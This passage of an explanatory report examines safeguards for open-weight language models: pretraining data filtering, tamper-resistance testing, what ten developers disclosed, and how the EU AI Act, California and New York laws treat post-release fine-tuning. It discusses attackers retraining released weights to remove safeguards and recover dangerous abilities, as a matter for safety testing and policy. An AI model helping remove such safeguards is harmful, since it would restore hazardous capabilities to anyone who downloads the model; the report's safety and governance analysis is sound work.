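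A model that never learned virology might also be worse at using search tools to research it, since human experts find and use information in their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A good experiment would give filtered and unfiltered models the same tools and the same long, realistic task. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would offer more protection than the results on open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* suggested.

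Outsiders also have no easy way to check that a developer filtered its data as it claims. In principle, the developer could produce a cryptographic proof that certain documents were absent from training, without revealing the rest. This currently takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Even with such a proof, the model might have learned what those documents teach from other documents.

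Casper and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to do this work. Safeguards for open weights are expensive to develop and never completely reliable. Some major developers also impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder researchers who want to test their models in good faith.

### What developers publish

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular families of open-weight language models, each from a different developer, released between January and October 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, though some gave it only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after tampering. None mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures. The developers may have done work that they didn't describe,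 but outsiders can't count it as evidence of safety.

The survey didn't include Meta, Mistral, Moonshot or Xiaomi, and it ended before the 2026 releases. Developers' disclosures since then are hard to compare. Users can learn little from the filtering Moonshot reports for a new Kimi model, or from Z.ai's extra testing of GLM-5.3, without results showing what the models can do after retraining. AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro help users judge its hacking ability, but they don't cover how DeepSeek prepared its data.

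Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. Meta's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. How reassuring its ratings are depends on whether they describe the model as released or after an attacker has retrained it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives a fuller account of a hosted model, including how Meta secures the weights. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs and plans to release Muse Spark 1.2 with open weights. A safety assessment of a hosted model doesn't automatically apply to one that anyone can download.

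Thinking Machines Lab's tests of its Inkling models have come closest to OpenAI's example. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card that states which models a new model derives from, how its developer aligned it and how it performed in safety tests. If developers added the results of tampering tests, along with the budget and methods they assumed, buyers and regulators could compare models directly.

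### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a tampering test. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case they must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

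The Act doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include fine-tuning. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Under the code, developers should match the methods that relevant attackers could use to bring out a model's abilities, including fine-tuning. Their safeguards should also be able to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. The developer of a powerful open-weight model probably couldn't meet these commitments without testing a tampered copy. But the code doesn't specify what budget to assume an attacker has or what result counts as a pass.

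OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they can try to show compliance another way.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to test how a model behaves after it has been tampered with. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers explain how their tests addressed modifications made after training, but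 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The federal government has no such requirement either. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. The federal government decided against a ban on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but several states and federal agencies had already barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. Such bans depend on where the developer is based, so they would still apply to a Chinese model that passed a rigorous tampering test.

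The thresholds in these laws also leave out many models. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. If each processor managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a typical rate, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a third of the European threshold and 3% of the Californian one. On this estimate, none of these laws would automatically have required OpenAI to assess gpt-oss for catastrophic risks or to fine-tune it as an attacker would. The Commission can, however, designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.
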